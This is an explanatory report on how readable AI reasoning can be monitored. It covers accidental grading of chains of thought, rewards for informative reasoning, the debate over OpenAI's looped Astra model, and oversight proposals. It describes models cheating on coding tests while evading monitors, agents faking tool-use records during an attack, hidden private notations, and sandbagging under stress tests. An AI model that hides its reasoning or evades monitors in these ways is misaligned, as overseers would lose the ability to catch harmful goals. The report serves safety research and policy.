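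The methods described above differ in how much they pressure a model to hide its reasoning. A language-consistency reward depends on which language the model uses, so it gives the model little reason to conceal a plan. A weaker-reader reward carries a greater risk of encouraging concealment because it depends on whether the solution is convincing. Korbak and colleagues warn that even a reward that does not depend on the reasoning can shape it.

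### Accidental grading of reasoning

OpenAI discovered that it had applied some of this pressure by mistake. In part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, the language models that scored the attempts could see the chains of thought. OpenAI found the problem by building a system to detect such cases and scanning its earlier training runs. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives an outside assessment in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

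OpenAI concluded that the grading probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to reasoning, nearly always on more samples than in the accidents, and the properties it tracked did not change.

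Redwood Research mostly agreed, and the reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about rare statements. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down each time, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. This would happen in only 15 of every million attempts, too few to move an overall score. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

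Small percentages can still involve a lot of training. In the review's hypothetical run of ten trillion tokens, the grader sees 1.5% of the attempts and the reasoning changes at most 1% of its scores, which would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI does not publish the real scale, so outsiders can't work out how much pressure the model received.

The reviewer also thought that other influences might matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. New models sometimes learn from the outputs of earlier ones and could inherit their habits, and rewards for good final answers can also affect the reasoning. A commenter on the review added that imitating old chains of thought might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, which is also a risk with DeepSeek's corrected examples.

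### Rewarding information instead of appearance

Bakker and Anwar tried to improve monitorability without using a monitor's verdict, so that the model would have no particular monitor to evade. Their reward measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output that follows it:

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

Here x is the prompt, z_i is the reasoning in attempt i, o_i is its output, |o_i| is the output's length in tokens, and n is the number of attempts. π is the probability the model gives to the output. Suppose there are two attempts, and the first has a one-token output. The probability of that output is 0.8 after the first attempt's reasoning and 0.2 after the second attempt's reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the output were equally likely after either piece of reasoning, the reward would be zero. Training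 concentrates on the least informative attempts.

A model could earn this reward by inventing a code, so a penalty discourages it from changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. For example, the penalty would apply if the model suddenly started using "harbor" to mean "cheat on the tests".

The researchers first trained a 120-billion-parameter model to reason briefly, which lowered its monitorability on GPQA from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss but added back 20% of the tokens saved. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the loss and added back 28% of the tokens saved. Rewarding longer reasoning was competitive in this experiment, so their special reward may not be needed to undo compression.

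It made more difference for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor. The cheating rate fell from 86% to 27%, and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating, up from 1% before. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. A reward for length produced reasoning that was about as long, but the monitor caught just 4% of the cheating.

This method depends on the model's reasoning being readable at the start. If a model already reasons in abstract tokens, a private symbol can earn full reward for predicting the output, and the penalty preserves the symbol's existing meaning. Bakker and Anwar treat legibility as a separate problem that still needs work. They also say it is not yet known whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

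### Where the cost has been measured

DeepSeek's language test comes closest to measuring the cost of readability as defined above, because it compares training with and without one reward. But the unconstrained model mixed human languages, so the test measures the cost of suppressing that mixture rather than the cost of giving up a mature private notation. The weaker-reader experiments have the same limitation, and they also use extra models and training rounds, which makes the computation unequal.

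Ramji and colleagues trained a model to reason in a private notation, but they compared accuracy with one answer per problem. On MATH-500, the symbols scored 1.8 points lower than words but used so few tokens that 11 attempts in symbols would need no more than one in words. A program could then pick the most common of the 11 answers. If voting added more than 1.8 points, keeping the reasoning readable would lower accuracy on that test for the same amount of computation when the model is in use. If it added less, words would still be more accurate. A full comparison would also have to equalise the computation used in training.

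## Should developers trade readability for performance?

The researchers in this debate mostly agree that readable reasoning is worth keeping for now. They disagree about whether a small loss is acceptable, and about whether competing developers would stop at a small loss. The dispute became public in September 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By early December, Europe had a channel for reporting monitorability to a regulator, and six companies had promised the US government they would hire auditors, but no rule limited how much of a model's reasoning could be unreadable.

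### What the 2025 joint paper asked for

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They asked developers to create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, three of the paper's many authors, later disagreed over Astra.

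The last request leaves developers a lot of discretion. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version of the model. If a new architecture has no monitorable chain of thought, the developer might consider whether to proceed, and would explain the decision in the system card if it released the model. But a developer might accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in the model's alignment. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm commitment to protect the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

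The authors also signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online assessment posted the next day, the technique reportedly resembled the one in Geiping and colleagues' work. Korbak and colleagues had cited that work as an example of an architecture that could make models harder to monitor.

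Hashim reports that Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", and that Kokotajlo responded with expletives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who called the design "potentially reckless". His reason was that in July, several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators worked out what happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought.

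Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki said he replied to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting.

Adler's "red line" was stricter than anything in the 2025 paper, which recommended that developers weigh and document such designs but did not forbid them. The paper also recommended openness, which is harder to reconcile with the public first learning of the design from a leak.

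### How much is a factor of two?

The online assessment concluded from Pachocki's figure that the first reactions had been too gloomy. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice does about as much hidden sequential work as an ordinary 64-layer model, and there is no obvious reason it should be harder to monitor. It may even be slightly easier, because it has to use the same weights both times. The assessment's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops, but OpenAI has not published the number of loops or the depth of GPT-4.

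Doubling the depth could still matter. In earlier experiments on open models, the same author and colleagues found that models with about 1.3 times as many layers had twice the no-CoT time horizon. If loops worked as well as layers, doubling the depth would multiply that horizon by about six. The author expects loops to add less than new layers do, and warns that the experiments had several confounding factors.

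Evading a monitor seems to require a larger increase in depth. Joey Yudelson roughly estimates that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents attempt secret side tasks. The author lowered an earlier estimate of the increase needed after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents faked records of their tool use, because a model that can do this could hide further reasoning in those records. The author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough to plan such a deception silently, but thinks that 10 or 20 times might be.

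Geoffrey Irving, another author of the 2025 paper, objected to relying on depth limits at all. Experts in circuit complexity, the study of what computations of limited depth can do, had told Irving that a limit is useful only if it is very low. A model that writes a readable token every few hundred layers could still do a lot of computation between those tokens.

### Does a small step set a precedent?

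Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. Hashim describes a stricter view, that any step that weakens monitoring is "crossing the Rubicon" because it breaks the norm that developers never give up monitorability for performance.

Looping is easier to extend than ordinary depth, which supports this worry. To make an ordinary model deeper, a developer has to train a larger one, which takes more compute throughout training. A looped model can train mostly with few loops and then run with more. Geiping and colleagues' model averaged 32 loops in training and used 64 when run. Greenblatt therefore pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" currently set low. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at greater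 depth, whether its silent reasoning was above the trend for earlier models, and whether the design made much deeper successors a natural next step.

Published research gives some reason to doubt that developers would trade away much readability for performance. Larger looped models have used fewer loops. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest so far at 20 billion parameters, uses two. But the assessment relied on an AI-written summary for much of this literature, and none of these models is close to Astra's scale.

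A complete ban on looping would at least be easy to state, whereas a rule that allows some looping needs a numerical limit, and nobody has agreed on one. In Astra's system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not say what the limit was.

A ban would also miss much of the problem, because developers could obey it and still build models that write down less and less of their reasoning. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture, and the link between better pretraining and silent reasoning supports this. But architecture is one of the few causes that a developer can choose to avoid.

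### What a developer stands to gain

Kahn cites studies in which looped models needed 50% to 90% less computing power to match ordinary ones, but in the research described earlier, looping saved memory and little or no computation. The online assessment cites a more modest figure from another paper, in which running a block of layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion.

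Kahn adds that hidden reasoning makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on a company's outputs. But a company can get most of that protection by keeping a readable chain of thought private, as OpenAI has done since its first reasoning model.

Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Developers and customers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use it to build better misuse detectors. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* nevertheless expresses doubt that companies would keep their models' reasoning readable if models with unreadable reasoning turned out to be much more capable.

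### Two developers and one temptation

A simple game shows why developers might give up readability even if they all value it. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to adopt a more efficient but unreadable notation. A developer that adopts it gains 3 points, but each adoption also takes 2 points from both developers, because a serious incident that nobody detects in time would damage trust in the whole industry.

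| | B stays readable | B adopts the notation |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays readable** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| **A adopts the notation** | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B keeps its models' reasoning readable, A gets 1 point by adopting the notation and 0 by keeping its own models' reasoning readable. If B adopts the notation, A loses 1 point by adopting it too and 2 by not adopting it. Each developer therefore does better by adopting the notation, whatever the other does. Both end up at −1 and neither can oversee its models well, although both would have preferred to stay at 0.

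Developers who agree about the danger can still be tempted to trade readability for performance. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that leaders including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in September that AI development needed to slow down. Each company still had to compete with the others.

The outcome can change if the developers face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other has done. Suppose they choose every six months, each period matters 20% less than the one before, and both use the notation permanently once either discovers that the other has switched. If B discovers A's switch after one period, A gains 1 point but loses 4 over all later periods, so A ends up worse off. If B takes two years to find out, A gains about 3 points and loses only about 2. A benefits from switching secretly if it can hide the switch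 for more than about 18 months.

### Would unreadable models hold their makers back?

Developers may be less tempted to trade readability for performance than the table suggests. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that no satisfactory theory predicts how a model's training will carry over to new situations, so developers have to check by observation. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the chain of thought, but its tests show that this method is becoming less reliable. Pachocki blames the two trends described earlier, growing capability without a chain of thought and better control over the chain of thought. He also blames the way models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which developers often have to supervise, making it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning.

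Pachocki therefore expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". A developer that adopts an unreadable notation might have a more efficient model but be unable to show that the model is safe enough to release or train further. Wang, Low and colleagues describe monitorability as a core part of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

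In the game, assume that a developer that adopts the notation loses 2 points from the delay. If B stays readable, A gets −1 by adopting the notation and 0 by staying readable. If B has already adopted it, A gets −3 by adopting it too and −2 by staying readable. A therefore does better by staying readable in both cases. This holds for any loss greater than 1 point.

The argument works only if developers stop when they lose confidence. A company with lower standards would keep going, and OpenAI itself released Astra after measuring a decline in monitorability. Pachocki also thinks the best reason to train smarter models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI, which could lead a worried developer to continue. A company might also regain confidence by monitoring actions or internal activations, and then a lack of readable text would no longer hold it back.

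Pachocki does not expect self-restraint to be enough. He writes in the essay that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He calls for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Enforcement would place the private burden on every developer, including those that do not already bear it.

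### Who would measure what?

The proposed remedies differ in how directly they address unreadable reasoning. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Remedy | What it would measure | Who would check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commitment by laboratories | Compliance with an agreed standard | The companies or a shared body | General pledges only; no agreed monitorability standard |
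| Ceiling on opaque computation | Opaque serial depth | Independent evaluators | Proposed |
| Published no-CoT results | What models can do without written reasoning | Developers, ideally with outside verification | Voluntary and partial |
| Outside audits | Safety controls, and monitorability if the standards include it | Auditors hired by the companies | Promised by 31 December |
| EU code of practice | Monitorability, as part of a developer's report on its model | The EU's AI Office | In operation for companies that sign |
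| New legal duties | Whether people can still scrutinise an AI system | Presumably regulators and courts | Proposed |

**Joint commitments.** Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard, and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. The pledges that companies have signed are broader. The latest, the Dumfries House Principles, lists ten principles for "responsible development", according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

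**Opaque computation.** The most detailed plan is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), under which companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, the measure of hidden sequential computation that Sheffield and colleagues refined. They would report it for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This would include internal prototypes, because abandoning a design costs less early on. A company could protect its secrets by giving the depth as a multiple of a public model's, such as "1.8 times". Outside evaluators could check the figure without seeing the design, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims.

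Redwood Research proposes disclosure and leaves companies to publish their own policies on how much depth a given performance gain justifies. Disclosure alone could still help in the repeated game, because the proposal suggests reviews about every six months and a secret switch would take about 18 months to become worthwhile. However, depth is an incomplete measure, since agents that share parts of their internal memory could exchange unreadable messages with only a small increase in depth.

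**No-CoT results.** Depth also doesn't capture gains in silent reasoning from better pretraining, so Redwood Research suggests a second measure. It compares how much a change improves a model's ability without written reasoning (no-CoT ability) with how much it improves the model's overall ability. Suppose that in past models a 10-point rise in overall ability came with a 4-point rise in no-CoT ability. A new architecture that adds 5 points overall should then add about 2 points of no-CoT ability. If it adds 6 points of no-CoT ability instead, it has shifted much more of the model's reasoning out of the written text.

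The proposal also calls for stress tests in which a model is given an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and tries to finish both without being caught. Testers would train some versions to hide better, since a model that is only asked to hide might deliberately do badly. OpenAI has published some results on monitorability and on performance without chain of thought, but no rule requires its competitors to do the same.

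**Audits.** On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, explains that the plan centres on independent audits and internal controls, and leaves the United States with self-regulation that is only "morally binding". The companies have until 31 December to hire auditors, and the standards for internal controls are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Auditors may therefore start work before they know what to check, and those standards will determine whether they examine hidden reasoning.

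The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to putting into effect the 2025 paper's request that developers evaluate and report monitorability. The code is voluntary, but Constantin points out that companies that sign it file this report with the AI Office. The filing gives a regulator information that outsiders lacked when the news about Astra broke, but it does not limit opaque computation, and the public may never see it.

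**Legal duties.** A law could bind even companies that sign no voluntary commitments. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argued in *Suspicious Minds*, a November article in the legal publication Lawfare, that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that capability gains must not come at the expense of scrutiny. They begin with the year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. When an agent does something like this, investigators need to establish what it was trying to do, and its written reasoning may be the best evidence they have. To enforce a duty to keep AI open to scrutiny, a court or regulator would still need a threshold for when a model is too hard to monitor, and none has yet been agreed for either opaque depth or no-CoT ability.
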